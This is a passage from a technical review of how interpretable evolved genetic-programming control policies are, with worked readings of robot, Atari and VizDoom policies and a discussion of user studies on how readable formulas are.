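$$\text{hip}_1 = k_1, \qquad \text{knee}_1 = \frac{\dot k_1}{l_5}, \qquad \text{hip}_2 = \frac{l_7}{\dot k_1} - h_2 + b, \qquad \text{knee}_2 = b - k_2$$

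The angles of the two knees are $k_1$ and $k_2$, $h_2$ is the angle of the second hip, $b$ is the tilt of the body, and $l_5$ and $l_7$ are lidar readings.

Videau scores complexity with almost the same weights as Hein and colleagues. The walking policy scores lower than the lander policy (16 against 28), yet Videau finds it much harder to understand and says that one can hardly tell from the formulas how the robot will move. Videau attributes this to walking being a more abstract goal. A lander has to reach a certain position at a low speed, and its inputs include position and speed, whereas none of the walking robot's inputs corresponds to walking.

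Videau suggests that the second leg keeps the robot balanced, because its formulas use the tilt of the body and the first leg's do not. This is plausible but untested. Someone could test it by fixing $b$ at zero in the second leg's two formulas and seeing whether the robot falls over. Videau is also slightly wrong to say that the first leg depends only on its own knee, since the command for that knee also uses a lidar reading.

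The formula for the second hip contains the fraction $l_7/\dot k_1$, which goes beyond the simulator's command limits of −1 and 1 whenever the first knee's speed is smaller than the lidar reading. If the two angles are small, the second hip then turns with full force one way while the first knee is bending and the other way while it is straightening. This helps explain how the legs keep time with each other, but it depends on the limits, which are not in the formula.

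### Reading sin(exp(s8))

The hopper policy sets the torques of three motors. The third command is the long formula with a logarithm quoted earlier. The other two are shorter:

$$a_1 = \sin(e^{s_8}), \qquad a_2 = -6.26\,\big(s_7 + \sin(s_3 + s_7)\big)$$

Videau prints this policy without an explanation and notes that the meaning of the hopper's inputs is only partly known. A reader who has no idea what $s_8$ measures can still calculate the first command:

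| $s_8$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.41 | −0.97 | 0.89 |

When $s_8$ is below about 1.14, the command is positive and the motor pushes in the same direction. Above that, the command swings between −1 and 1, faster as $s_8$ grows. These would move a leg in very different ways, and the reader can't tell which one occurs without knowing the range of $s_8$.

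Looking up the inputs is risky because the widely used hopper documented by the Farama Foundation runs in the simulator MuJoCo, while Videau used a version for a different simulator, Bullet. In the MuJoCo version, the first command is the torque on the thigh. An older page from Gym lists that robot's 11 inputs, with all the positions before all the velocities, so number 8 would be a velocity. The list doesn't fit Videau's hopper, since another of Videau's policies for it uses an input numbered 14. Someone who used the list anyway could write an explanation that looks sensible but describes the wrong robot.

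Two of Videau's other hopper policies never push the thigh backwards, which suggests that $\sin(e^{s_8})$ may not either. In one LGP policy, the first command is always 0.36. In another, it is 0.61 when $s_{13}$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

The standard Bullet hopper has 15 inputs, and input 8 is the angle of the thigh joint, scaled so that −1 and 1 are the ends of its range. If Videau's version orders its inputs the same way, $a_1$ always lies between 0.36 and 1, so the formula always pushes the thigh in the same direction, and hardest when the joint is a little past the middle of its range. Gravity, the ground and the other two joints presumably bring the thigh back.

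The second command also becomes clearer. In the same order, $s_7$ is how far the body leans and $s_3$ is its forward speed. For small values the formula is close to $-6.26\,(2s_7 + s_3)$, which reaches the motor's limit once the sum in brackets is above 0.16 or below −0.16. The command therefore works almost as a switch controlled by lean and speed together. The third command remains obscure because its logarithm contains the thigh's angle multiplied by the forward speed, and it is hard to think of a reason for multiplying them.

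Wilson's slides show the same policy as Python code, but the code does not match the formula in Videau's report, so a reader who carefully checked the formula would be checking a different controller. The third command in the code contains the constant 5.86, which is missing from the report. When $s_{10}$ is 0.5, leaving it out changes the number inside the outer sine by 2.93 radians, or nearly half a turn, which almost reverses the command.

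### Which policies get an explanation

Authors choose which of their policies to explain, and Videau's scores, where higher is better, show how much that choice can matter. The second search in the table, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by behavior, such as the average angle of a leg, and each program competes only with others in its cell.

| Task | Tree-based GP | LGP | Neural network | What Videau explained |
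|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 288 | 262 | 269 | The LGP policy |
| Walking | 269 | 257 | 299 | Parts of the tree-based policy |
| Walking, MAP-Elites | 281 | 300 | 299 | Neither |
| Hopper | 999 | 949 | 2,605 | Neither |
| Hopper, MAP-Elites | 2,152 | 1,450 | 2,605 | Neither |

In the moon landing, tree-based GP scored higher than LGP and the network, but Videau explained the LGP policy. The tree-based policy would have been a harder case:

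$$\text{main engine} = -(2\dot x + x) - 0.2, \qquad \text{side engines} = -19.77\,\big(\dot y - \dot\theta\,(x + 1)\big)$$

In the policy as printed, the main engine's output doesn't depend on the craft's height or vertical speed, while the side engines respond to vertical speed. The policy would make more sense with the two lines swapped, so this may be a printing mistake. The report doesn't discuss it.

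The best walking policy has no explanation either. Videau argues that the policies from MAP-Elites remain interpretable because they are about as complex as the earlier ones and use a similar number of inputs, so the evidence is again program size. A reader also could not tell from size or number of inputs that the hopper policies from the ordinary search had learned to stand still, which is one of the most important facts in the table.

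Other policies look more complicated than they are. One swings a hanging pole upright and balances it by moving a cart:

$$\dot\theta + 6.6\sin\theta - \cos\theta + e^{z}, \qquad z = \begin{cases} \dot x & \text{if } \sin\theta > -0.76 \\ 15\dot x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the pole is upright and everything is at rest, $-\cos\theta$ is −1 and $e^{z}$ is 1, so they cancel. Near that position, the formula is roughly $\dot\theta + 6.6\,\theta + \dot x$, a weighted sum that an engineer would recognise. When the pole hangs straight down at rest, the formula gives 2, a firm push that starts the swing. LGP found a simpler policy for the same task, $4.24\,(9.45\sin\theta + 2\dot\theta + \dot x)$, which scored 887, compared with 893 for the first. Wilson's code for the first policy has `s[3]` and `s[4]` where Videau writes $\sin\theta$ and $\dot\theta$, and few readers would be able to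 work out this explanation from the code.

Videau describes two experiments that produced programs that were hard to interpret. One evolved programs to imitate a trained neural network, and repeatedly added the network's action to the training data wherever a program's choice differed too much. The programs performed poorly and grew much larger, and Videau includes one as an example of an unintelligible policy. The other experiment gave the programs reusable modules, which programmers use to make code easier to follow. The evolved modules had no clear meaning and kept calling each other, which made the programs harder to read than programs without them.

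On mountain car, tree-based GP scored 99.3 with a policy that exploited the overflow protection in the programs' own operations. Overflow happens when a number is too large for the computer to store. The best policy without this trick scored 97.6. Videau prints an alternative, $(11.14 - 36.17\dot x)\,\dot x$. The car's speed in this task never exceeds 0.07, so the bracket stays between 8.6 and 13.7, and the policy always pushes in the direction of travel. Hein and colleagues found the same rule, but here the force varies slightly.

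### Small graphs for simulated robots

The most prominent study in which researchers explain their own graph-based GP policies is by Nadizar and colleagues. It won the best paper award at EuroGP, a European conference on genetic programming, in 2024. The policies' graphs stayed small even when the policies performed about as well as state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. The project page, *Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, calls the policies "simple and transparent" for this reason. The researchers could also explain the policies, which is better evidence of interpretability than graph size because they had to make sense of the programs to do so.

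Authors' explanations of their own policies are evidence of how interpretable those policies are to a particular kind of reader. In the talk *Interpretable Control Policies*, Nadizar (2025) described interpretability as "inherently subjective" and dependent on the user and the task. Authors chose the operations and ran the search, so they are about as well prepared as a reader can be. An engineer who has to approve or repair the controller would start with much less knowledge of it.

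In *Searching for a Diversity of Interpretable Graph Control Policies*, Nadizar and Wilson (2024) combined Cartesian GP with MAP-Elites on two navigation and two locomotion tasks. Their grid sorts policies by behaviour and graph structure. The method produced better policies than a standard evolutionary search, and some that coped with faults such as a damaged sensor. They argue that a varied set of policies is easier to interpret than a single one because it gives insight into the task.

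The hopper supports this argument, since the two LGP policies made $\sin(e^{s_8})$ much easier to understand. But a set also gives the reader more to study. Videau's grid for the walking robot contained 2,483 programs, of which only 441 gave different outputs on a sample of inputs. Even 441 is far too many to read, so someone has to choose among them. Videau also found no general walking program that could produce several gaits, as each program seemed to have just one.

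In LGP, one program can control all of a robot's motors, or each motor can have its own. Videau had hoped that a single linear program would calculate intermediate results that several commands could share, but the programs did not do this, and they tended to contain more nested conditions than the trees. *MAPLE* (Vacher, 2025) instead gives each motor command its own linear program. On simulated robots in MuJoCo, these teams of programs outperformed earlier GP methods and a small neural network, and they matched a larger network on the robots with few motors. Vacher and colleagues later reported that MAPLE performed as well as their more elaborate graphs of linear programs, with smaller models.

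Vacher bases the case for interpretability on separate programs, which let readers see which parts of the state each action needs. The backward pass that deletes useless lines can list those inputs automatically. This list can help an engineer who wants to know what a broken sensor would affect. However, like an attention map, it doesn't show how the controller uses the inputs. Knowing that the hopper's first command needs only $s_8$ reveals almost nothing about how the thigh moves. Separate programs also leave the reader to work out how the joints act together.

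### A thesis that prints no programs

Mukhammadnaim's *Reinforced Linear Genetic Programming*, a 2023 undergraduate honours thesis from Dalhousie University, makes a broader claim with less support. It describes its linear representation as "easy to digest for humans" but prints no evolved programs, so readers can't check the claim from the thesis.

Its results tables report only performance. For each generation, they give the highest, mean, median and lowest scores in the population, averaged over repeated experiments. In the last generation on cart-pole, the best LGP programs averaged 466 out of a possible 500. The code is public, but its settings don't specify a random seed, so another run would evolve different programs.

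The thesis's main proposal makes the listings less informative. In ordinary LGP, a person decides in advance which register stands for which action. Mukhammadnaim wanted the system to learn this by means of Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each choice. After the program has run, the system finds the register with the largest value, looks up that register's row in the table, and takes the action with the highest entry. The table starts with zeros, and the system updates it while the controller is running:

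$$Q(R_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(R_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\big(r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(R_{t+1}, a) - Q(R_t, a_t)\big)$$

$R_t$ is the winning register at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the table entry. The cart-pole table has only three rows and two columns, but it is part of the policy and is missing from the program listing.

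With its registers reset to 0, the seven-line program for cart-pole ends with R0 = 0, R1 = (θ + ω)/2 and R2 = (θ + ω − v)². In ordinary LGP, R2 doesn't affect the action, and the controller pushes right when R1 is positive. With Q-learning, the register with the largest value determines which row of the table sets the action, so the lines that calculate R2 matter. For θ = 0.05, ω = −0.02 and v = 0.3, R1 is 0.015 and R2 is 0.0729, so the row for R2 determines whether the controller pushes left or right. R0 can never exceed R2, because R2 is a square. Depending on the rows for R1 and R2, the same program could always push left, always push right, or follow either of two exactly opposite rules.

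During learning, the system also takes some actions at random. For cart-pole, the probability of a random action is initially set to 70 per cent and falls over time, so some of the behaviour behind the scores came from neither the program nor the table. The best programs with Q-learning also performed worse than those from ordinary LGP. They averaged 213 on cart-pole, less than half the score of ordinary LGP, and fell just short of the standard for solving mountain car, which ordinary LGP met.

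### What other people can check

Defenders of evolved policies reasonably answer worries about authors explaining their own work by pointing out that anyone can check a printed program, regardless of who chose it or what they said about it. For example, Videau's report introduces LGP with a six-line listing meant to calculate $\frac{7}{x}\,(z + 2y + \sin y)$, but the last line adds two registers instead of multiplying them. For $x = 2$, $y = 0$ and $z = 3$, the formula gives 10.5 and the listing gives 6.5. A patient reader can find even this small error without a computer, whereas no one could spot one wrong weight in a printed neural network.

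The reply holds only if authors publish the whole policy: the exact constants, the order and scaling of the inputs, the limits on the commands, the rules for protected operations and any learned table. Public code can supply most of this. Inria's *eXplainable GP-based RL Policy* contains Videau's software and a notebook for displaying and running a saved policy. Gegelati's *GECCO 2025 Artefacts* provides the code and experimental results for MAPLE.

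Publishing one policy still doesn't show how typical it is. To find out, a second team could draw finished policies at random, give them to people who had not seen the controllers run, and ask them to predict in writing how each policy will behave before starting the simulator. Some of these tests would be quick. If the above reading of $\sin(e^{s_8})$ is right, the command to the hopper's thigh motor never becomes negative while the joint stays within its limits, so a single recorded run could disprove that reading.

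## Game-playing programs that take in pixels

To interpret $\sin(e^{s_8})$, a reader must know that $s_8$ is the angle of the hopper's thigh joint. When a program plays a video game from the screen, its inputs have no such fixed meaning. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels, and the same pixel may show part of a ball in one frame and empty background in the next. A formula that uses one pixel is as easy to calculate as one that uses a joint angle, but a reader who hasn't seen the picture can't tell what the pixel's value represents. Decomposability requires meaningful inputs, so it is harder to achieve in these programs.

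Gumin and colleagues mention two ways GP researchers have handled Atari screens. Some programs take in the full grid of pixels and use instructions that operate on whole images. Others take in a compressed version of the screen.

### Instructions that work on pictures

*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues, 2018) uses the full grid. Its programs are Cartesian GP graphs with 40 nodes, and they take in the screen as three grids of numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The paper lists more than 50 functions that a node can apply. Many are ordinary arithmetic, applied to every pixel at once. Others calculate a statistic such as the mean, or cut, rotate and join lists of pixels. Each program has one output for each of up to 18 joystick actions, and the controller takes the action with the highest output. If an output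 is still a grid, the system uses its average.

Some of these functions are easier to understand because their results are pictures. For example, a node that tests whether each red value is greater than 0.5 produces a black-and-white picture showing where red is strong. A reader can look at the picture and see whether it picks out the ball, without making the 33,600 comparisons by hand. *On Interpretability in Multimodal Biomedical Image Analysis* uses simulatability and decomposability to assess evolved image-processing programs, and argues that they can be interpretable by design.

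Other functions are less helpful than their names suggest. One called AVG_DIFFERENCES takes the difference between each value in a list and the next, then averages the results. A reader might take this for a measure of how much detail the picture contains. But all the values in the middle cancel out, so the result for a list of $n$ pixels is just

$$\frac{x_n - x_1}{n - 1}$$

For a whole layer of the screen, it depends only on the first and last pixels, which are in opposite corners. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is always within 0.00003 of zero.

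Another function picks one value from a list. With its parameter set to 0.2, it picks the value 60 per cent of the way through, which on a full screen is around pixel 20,160. That pixel is 60 per cent of the way down one side of the screen if the system lists pixels row by row, but 60 per cent of the way across the top or bottom if it lists them column by column. As with the registers of a linear program, the reader needs a rule that isn't in the program, in this case the order in which the pixels are listed.

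### Programs that barely used the screen

Wilson and colleagues evolved players for more than 50 games and explained what they had found in three of them. The table gives average scores, with those of a professional human games tester and the best of five neural network methods for comparison:

| Game | Human | Best neural network | Evolved program | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,736 | 40,835 | 57,400 | Alternates between a crouching punch and a sideways move |
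| Centipede | 11,963 | 4,881 | 24,708 | Stays in the bottom left corner and fires |
| Boxing | 4.3 | 77.3 | 38.4 | Follows the opponent and traps it against the ropes |

In Kung-Fu Master, the program usually chooses the crouching punch based only on the average of one colour layer. Rearranging the pixels wouldn't change that average, so this part of the program would give the same result on a completely scrambled picture.

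The Centipede program that Wilson and colleagues print comes from early in the evolution and does not use the screen. Its only active output is the one for moving down and left while firing, so it repeats this action forever. Later programs use the screen to dodge enemies, but most of them then go back to the lower-left corner.

The later paper *Positional Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Wilson, Miller and colleagues, 2018) describes the Atari programs as having "constant or oscillatory behavior". Evolution favours such strategies because it selects for the total score over a whole game. If crouching punches are the safest attack on average, a program that always uses them will beat one that is still learning when to kick. The same thing can happen with neural networks. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hausknecht and colleagues on 61 games, in which some evolved controllers received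 random noise instead of the screen. The controllers given noise did best on seven games, while those given pixels did best on only five.

A benefit of readable programs is that they can show that the Centipede program ignores the screen, which can't be learned from its score. Someone who saw only that it scored twice as much as a human would probably assume that it had learned to track and shoot its enemies. Watching it stay in a corner would cast doubt on that, but it might still be responding to the screen in ways that hadn't yet affected its play. The graph rules this out because no path leads from the screen to the active output, so the program will do the same thing whatever the screen shows. An engineer could conclude, without running the program, that it would keep going to the corner even in a version of the game where the corner was dangerous.

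One of the researchers tried the Kung-Fu Master strategy by hand, scored better than when playing normally, and now attacks only with crouching punches. This is a very small test, but it is one of the few cases in which somebody acted on what they learned from an evolved program.

These examples don't show that programs are easy to read when they make real use of the picture, because the programs explained most clearly are simple ones. The Boxing program has to respond to its opponent's position. Wilson and colleagues describe what its player does on screen but not how the program does it, saying only that the program is more complex and manipulates its input more.

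Even in the simple cases, the researchers observed the values of the nodes during play as well as studying the graphs. Their diagram of the Kung-Fu Master program leaves out every output that was never activated, but one of those outputs could still be activated on a screen that the program had not encountered.

Wilson and colleagues call the simplicity of some programs "disconcerting" and say that such players do not seem to have learned about the game. One remedy is to make the game less predictable, which they did in their own tests by repeating the previous action on a random quarter of the frames. Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, evolved pipelines of separate modules for Atari. Their results were comparable to those of black-box methods when no frames were skipped at random. Performance fell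 when frames were skipped, possibly because some of the policies depended on precise timing.

### Many small programs that bid to act

The best-known use of LGP on video games is the tangled program graph, which Kelly and Heywood (2017), in *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents*, introduced. It divides the work among many small linear programs, organised into teams. Each program comes with an action, such as "move left", or with a pointer to another team. A decision works like this:

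1. Every program in the starting team runs on the current screen. The number left in its register R0 is its bid.
2. The program with the highest bid wins. If it comes with a joystick action, the controller takes that action.
3. If it points to another team, the programs in that team bid in the same way, and so on until an action wins. A rule against repeating the same route prevents endless loops.

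Evolution starts with single teams of two to five programs. Mutation sometimes replaces a program's action with a pointer to an existing team, so graphs can grow. A larger graph survives only if it competes successfully with the smaller ones.

The programs in the 2017 study have up to 96 instructions and eight registers. Their input is a screen compressed to 42 × 32 tiles. For each tile, the system records which of eight colours are present and turns the eight yes-or-no answers into one number from 0 to 255. This makes the input smaller but not more meaningful. One colour alone gives the value 128, while the other seven together give 127. Two tiles with no colours in common can therefore have values that differ by only 1, and a program that compares them by subtraction will treat them as almost the same.

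Kelly and Heywood tested their graphs on 20 games where DQN, an early deep learning system, had failed to reach human level. The graphs scored higher than the other learning methods on 14 of the games and beat the human tester on seven. The best graph for each game had between 3 and 111 teams. All but one of these graphs averaged between 116 and 1,036 instructions per decision, and the exception needed 55 but scored nothing. The system skips structural introns when it runs a program, so these instruction counts presumably exclude the useless lines that are easiest to remove.

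In a later version, Kelly, Smith and Heywood (2019), in *Emergent Policy Discovery for Visual Reinforcement Learning through Tangled Program Graphs*, gave the programs all 33,600 pixels and no image-processing functions, only arithmetic, the cosine, logarithm and exponential, and a condition. Of the 12 games they report, these three show the range:

| Game | Teams in the graph | Teams used per decision | Instructions per decision | Share of pixels read per decision |
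|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 7 | 2 | 170 | 0.24% |
| Venture | 20 | 2 | 294 | 0.38% |
| Kangaroo | 109 | 7 | 1,213 | 1.38% |

These graphs are tiny compared with the neural networks in the same comparison, one of which had four million weights, but they still run far more instructions than a person could work through. At five seconds per instruction, a person would need about an hour and 40 minutes to trace a single decision in Kangaroo, and the controller makes dozens per second.

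### Whether readable parts make a readable whole

Tangled program graphs are arguably easier to read than their size suggests. A decision in Kangaroo uses only 7 of the 109 teams, so someone explaining that decision can ignore the rest, just as they could ignore the unused branches of Lipton's thousand-leaf decision tree.

Bidding makes a team different from a decision tree. A reader can understand a question in a tree, such as whether the blood pressure is over 150, by itself, but a bid only has meaning relative to the other bids. If a program for "fire" bids 40, whether the controller fires depends on what every other program in the team bids, and the bids have no common unit to help a reader guess. Adding one program that always bids 1,000 would completely change the team's behaviour, even though the other programs stayed the same. A reader could understand every program in a team and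 still have to compare them all to find out when each one wins.

Some programs never place the highest bid. *Emergent Braitenberg-style Behaviours for Navigating the ViZDoom 'My Way Home' Labyrinth* (Bayer, Smith and Heywood, 2024) calls these programs "hitchhikers" and leaves them in its printed graph. They are like semantic introns, except that each is a whole program. The backward pass would keep them because each one produces a bid, so finding them requires working out, for every screen that can occur, whether another program bids more.

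The researchers mostly learn from these graphs which pixels the programs use. In the tank game Battle Zone, Kelly and Heywood found that their best player made little use of the radar at the top of the screen, although it beat the human tester. That is useful to know, and an engineer might respond by checking whether enemies can surprise the player from behind.

Kelly and colleagues trace one decision in VizDoom, a first-person shooting game, through four teams of programs to the resulting shot. The first team's seven programs read pixels from all over the screen. The second team's five programs read mainly from the bar at the bottom that shows health and ammunition. The third team's four programs read many pixels near the player's weapon, and the researchers suggest that this team may be checking which weapon the player is holding.

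They do not print the programs' instructions, so the suggestion is based only on the location of the pixels the programs read. An attention map gives the same kind of evidence. The weapon is also in the middle of the lower screen, where a program might read pixels for other reasons. A simple test would be to swap the weapon in the picture and run the third team again.

Bayer and colleagues tried to make the whole graph small enough to understand. They note that an earlier graph for ten VizDoom tasks had over 17,000 instructions and used about 11,000 pixels. Their own graph controlled a player who had to find a green vest in a labyrinth of 8 rooms and 10 corridors, seeing only what was in front of them. The graph they print has two teams and at most 14 programs, because in this version one program makes the bid and another chooses the action. Each program has up to 128 instructions, so the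 graph could still contain almost 1,800 instructions.

The solutions used only 0.8 per cent of the screen, or about 150 pixels. Their average reward implies that they found the vest in roughly 64 to 77 per cent of tests, compared with about 10 per cent for DQN, which also had no long-term memory. Bayer and colleagues describe the strategy as a simple heuristic in the style of a Braitenberg vehicle, a machine whose sensors drive its movements directly, for example by turning it towards a light. This description is plausible, but it draws on an analysis of the player's movements as well as the programs.

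Smith and Heywood (2024), in *Interpreting Tangled Program Graphs Under Partially Observable Dota 2 Invoker Tasks*, looked for patterns across whole graphs. Their players receive 310 numbers from the game Dota 2 instead of pixels, and can store values in a shared memory. They found that a small set of game features determines when programs write to memory, and that the programs that choose actions mostly read the memory instead of the features. Knowing how information flows through the graph would help a reader decide where to look for a fault, but to predict an action, the reader would still need to know what the stored values mean.

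### Comparing a program with an attention map

People often use attention maps, also called saliency maps, to understand neural networks that play Atari. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common ways to make them. Gradient-based methods calculate how much a very small change in each pixel would change the network's output. Perturbation-based methods alter parts of the picture, run the network again and record how the output changes.

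These maps can be informative. The same paper cites research in which, as Atari players' scores improved, their attention became more like the gaze of human players. But two opposite policies can have the same map. Suppose one Pong player subtracts the paddle's height from the ball's and moves up if the result is positive, while another does the same calculation and moves down. A map that shows only the size of each pixel's influence would highlight the ball and the paddle equally for both, although the first player returns the ball and the second moves away from it. In a program, the difference would be a minus sign that a reader could see.

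In *Evolution of Inherently Interpretable Visual Control Policies*, De La Torre, Nadizar and colleagues (2025) used graph-based GP to evolve policies for three Atari games, limiting their size and building them from simple, well-understood operations. They then compared explanations from common techniques with those they got by interpreting the player's actual computational graph. They concluded that the graph gives a more complete view of how the player makes decisions and allows "full comprehension" of policies that play competitively. Nadizar said in the 2025 talk that such policies reveal what the controller "really does" better than conventional explanation techniques do.

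The result is credible but almost inevitable. The graph determines every action, while a map summarises part of that information, so the graph must be more complete. This doesn't establish how much of the graph a person can understand. The abstract mentions no outside judges, and "full comprehension" seems to be the researchers' own assessment of policies they had evolved.

An explanation technique that works well on the neural networks it was designed for may work badly on an evolved program. A function such as "greater than" jumps from 0 to 1, so a very slight change to a pixel usually has no effect on its output. A gradient-based saliency map of a program full of such comparisons could be almost blank, even if the program depended heavily on the picture. A perturbation-based map would do better because it is made with larger changes to the picture.

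### Scores and explanations in the 2026 follow-up

Berghegger and colleagues continued this work and reported results for Pong, Bowling, and Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. During evolution, they exposed each policy to several conditions to make it less likely to settle on a strategy that worked in only one. Their analysis confirmed that the search tends to get stuck on such strategies, a problem that Wilson and colleagues had also described.

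| Game | Average score, 2026 | Best score, 2026 | Average human score | Wilson and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.47 | 21 | 14.6 | 20 |
| Freeway | 26.09 | 28 | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| Bowling | 172.2 | 223 | 160.7 | 85.8 |

The new policies beat the average human at Pong and Bowling and came close at Freeway. The human averages differ between papers, however, and the 2018 paper gives 9.3 for Pong and 154.8 for Bowling. The new policies clearly improved on the 2018 programs only in Bowling, where the average score doubled. The small differences in the other games mean little because the two studies may have tested their programs under different conditions.

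Bowling also gives some idea of how much a readable policy might lower the score. The tangled program graph that Kelly and Heywood evolved for it in 2017 averaged 223.7, slightly more than the best score in the 2026 results, but it had 56 teams and needed 585 instructions for each decision. An engineer might accept a lower score if the policy really were much easier to understand.

In their competition entry, Berghegger and colleagues predict that their player's behaviour "could be fully explained" with expert knowledge, which is more cautious than the "full comprehension" of the 2025 paper. The entry contains no such explanation for any of the three games, and the results in the paper's abstract concern the scores and the search. Supporting the claim therefore requires a complete explanation of at least one policy that other people could check against the player's behaviour.

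A slide by Wilson describes a Bowling policy from a related project, in which one evolved program reduces the screen to positions on a small grid and another chooses the action. The policy presses the button when the character is in square (5,2), presses down when the ball is launched, and presses up when the ball is in square (4,3) or (4,5). Anyone who knows the game can follow these rules and test them in a few minutes. However, they leave out how the first program finds the ball and the character among the pixels, and if it mistook one for the other, predictions based on the rules would be wrong.

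## Tests with human readers

Testing a rule like "press up when the ball is in square (4,3)" on people is the only way to find out whether it is as easy to follow as it looks. Researchers have mostly run such tests with mathematical formulas that aren't control policies. A few tests used control policies, but hardly any of those policies came from GP.

The largest test is the online survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, which Virgolin and three colleagues published in 2020. They invited students and staff at their institutes, as well as Reddit and Twitter users. In about 35 days, 334 people answered eight questions each, for a total of 2,672 answers.

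### Two kinds of question about a formula

A computer generated 1,000 random formulas from four variables, some constants and eight operations: +, −, ×, ÷, powers, square roots, sine and cosine. It simplified them and threw out uninteresting ones, such as formulas that always give the same value. Each person got four questions on simulatability and four on decomposability, all with four answer options.

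Some simulatability questions gave a value for each variable and asked for the result. One used the formula

$$\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$$

with $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 6.28$, and offered −410, −41, 410 and −20.5. The top of the fraction is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. Other simulatability questions asked people to pick the right graph for a formula with one variable.

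The decomposability questions were about how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. One example is whether $5\sin^{0.5}(x-3.14)$ is bounded and always defined when $x$ goes from −1 to 1. The power of 0.5 is a square root, so the sine must not be negative, which rules out every $x$ above zero in this interval. The formula is bounded but not always defined, and a reader can work this out without calculating any values. Other questions were about whether a formula ever reaches zero or becomes negative, which an engineer would ask to find out whether a motor can reverse.

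People also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The team rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied their average by the share of correct answers, because someone who answers correctly but without confidence probably doesn't feel that they understand the formula.

The product of accuracy and average confidence can be the same for very different results. It is 36 per cent when 90 per cent of answers are right and average confidence is 0.4, and also when 45 per cent are right and average confidence is 0.8. The second case should worry anyone responsible for a machine much more, because people are misreading the formula and feel sure of themselves.

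### A score based on people's answers

To find out what makes a formula hard, the team described each one by four counts and merged the answers for formulas with the same counts. They dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73, and fitted this score, in per cent:

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

- $\ell$ is the size of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation.
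- $n_o$ is the number of operations.
- $n_{nao}$ is the number of non-arithmetic operations, meaning any except +, −, × and ÷.
- $n_{naoc}$ is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another.

Hein and colleagues chose the weights in their complexity score by hand, whereas these weights come from tests with readers. The team tested the fit by leaving out one group at a time and predicting its result from the others. The test $R^2$ was 0.545, so the score accounts for about half of the variation between groups. The average error was 26 per cent, so small differences in score between two formulas mean little.

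The score can separate formulas that a node count cannot. The table compares the rule from the cart-pole program, the hopper's first motor command and a plain sum of 15 variables:

| Formula | $\ell$ | $n_o$ | $n_{nao}$ | $n_{naoc}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta + \omega$ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 78.0 |
| $\sin(e^{s_8})$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |
| $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{15}$ | 29 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 66.3 |

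The first two formulas have three nodes each, but their scores differ by almost 12 points. The gap may be larger, because a later paper by the same group describes the last count as the length of the longest chain of non-arithmetic operations. If $\sin(e^{s_8})$ counts as a chain of two, it scores 61.7.

The sum scores about the same as $\sin(e^{s_8})$ although it is almost ten times as long. Each further variable in a sum lowers the score by only 0.9 points, while wrapping another function around an existing one lowers it by 8.6.

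There are good reasons to doubt that the two formulas are equally hard, because none of the 334 people surveyed saw either kind. The survey had no exponentials, and the score treats $e^x$ like a sine or a square root. The survey also had no sums of 15 variables. It used only four variables, so a sum of 15 terms would have simplified to something like $4x_1 + 5x_2 + 3x_3 + 3x_4$.

How interpretable a formula is also depends on what the reader wants to know. To get one value of $\sin(e^{s_8})$, a person presses two keys on a calculator, whereas the sum takes 14 additions, each a chance for error. But if one variable goes up by 0.1, the sum always goes up by 0.1, while $\sin(e^{s_8})$ may rise or fall. The sum is therefore harder to simulate but much easier to reason about. The survey team combined the answers to both kinds of question into one score, which cannot show this difference.

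### Writing formulas down from memory

An earlier experiment found almost the opposite for some formulas. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, Icke and Rosenberg (2012) tested 20 people who had or were studying for a graduate degree, in fields from physics to accounting. Participants saw each of 30 formulas on a screen for 10 seconds, wrote it down from memory with a tablet pen, and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). The first five formulas served only to show participants the range of difficulty.

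The table shows four of the other 25, with the score each would get from the 2020 survey's formula. I chose them for contrast.

| Formula | Size | Median difficulty | Correct, out of 20 | 2020 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{\sqrt{\log(t^2)}}$ | 5 | 0.25 | 19 | 49 |
| $\log x + \log y - \log t - \log x$ | 11 | 0.375 | 12 | 60 |
| $((t \times x)/u) - ((y-z)/x)$ | 11 | 0.625 | 2 | 74 |
| $0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x$ | 19 | 0.75 | 1 | 71 |

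The two studies rank these four formulas in nearly opposite orders. People found the chain of four nested functions easy and the weighted sum difficult, but the sum's 2020 score is 22 points higher. The studies agree better on very short formulas such as $0.5t$, which people found easy and which scores 78.

The task probably explains this, because ten seconds is enough to memorise "e, root, log, t squared" but not five numbers paired with five letters. An engineer with the weighted sum on paper would see at once what kind of formula it is. People can also reproduce a formula without understanding it. In the second formula, $\log x$ cancels out and leaves $\log y - \log t$, but a participant who missed this would still have got full marks for writing the formula down.

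Icke and Rosenberg also fitted a formula to the difficulty ratings:

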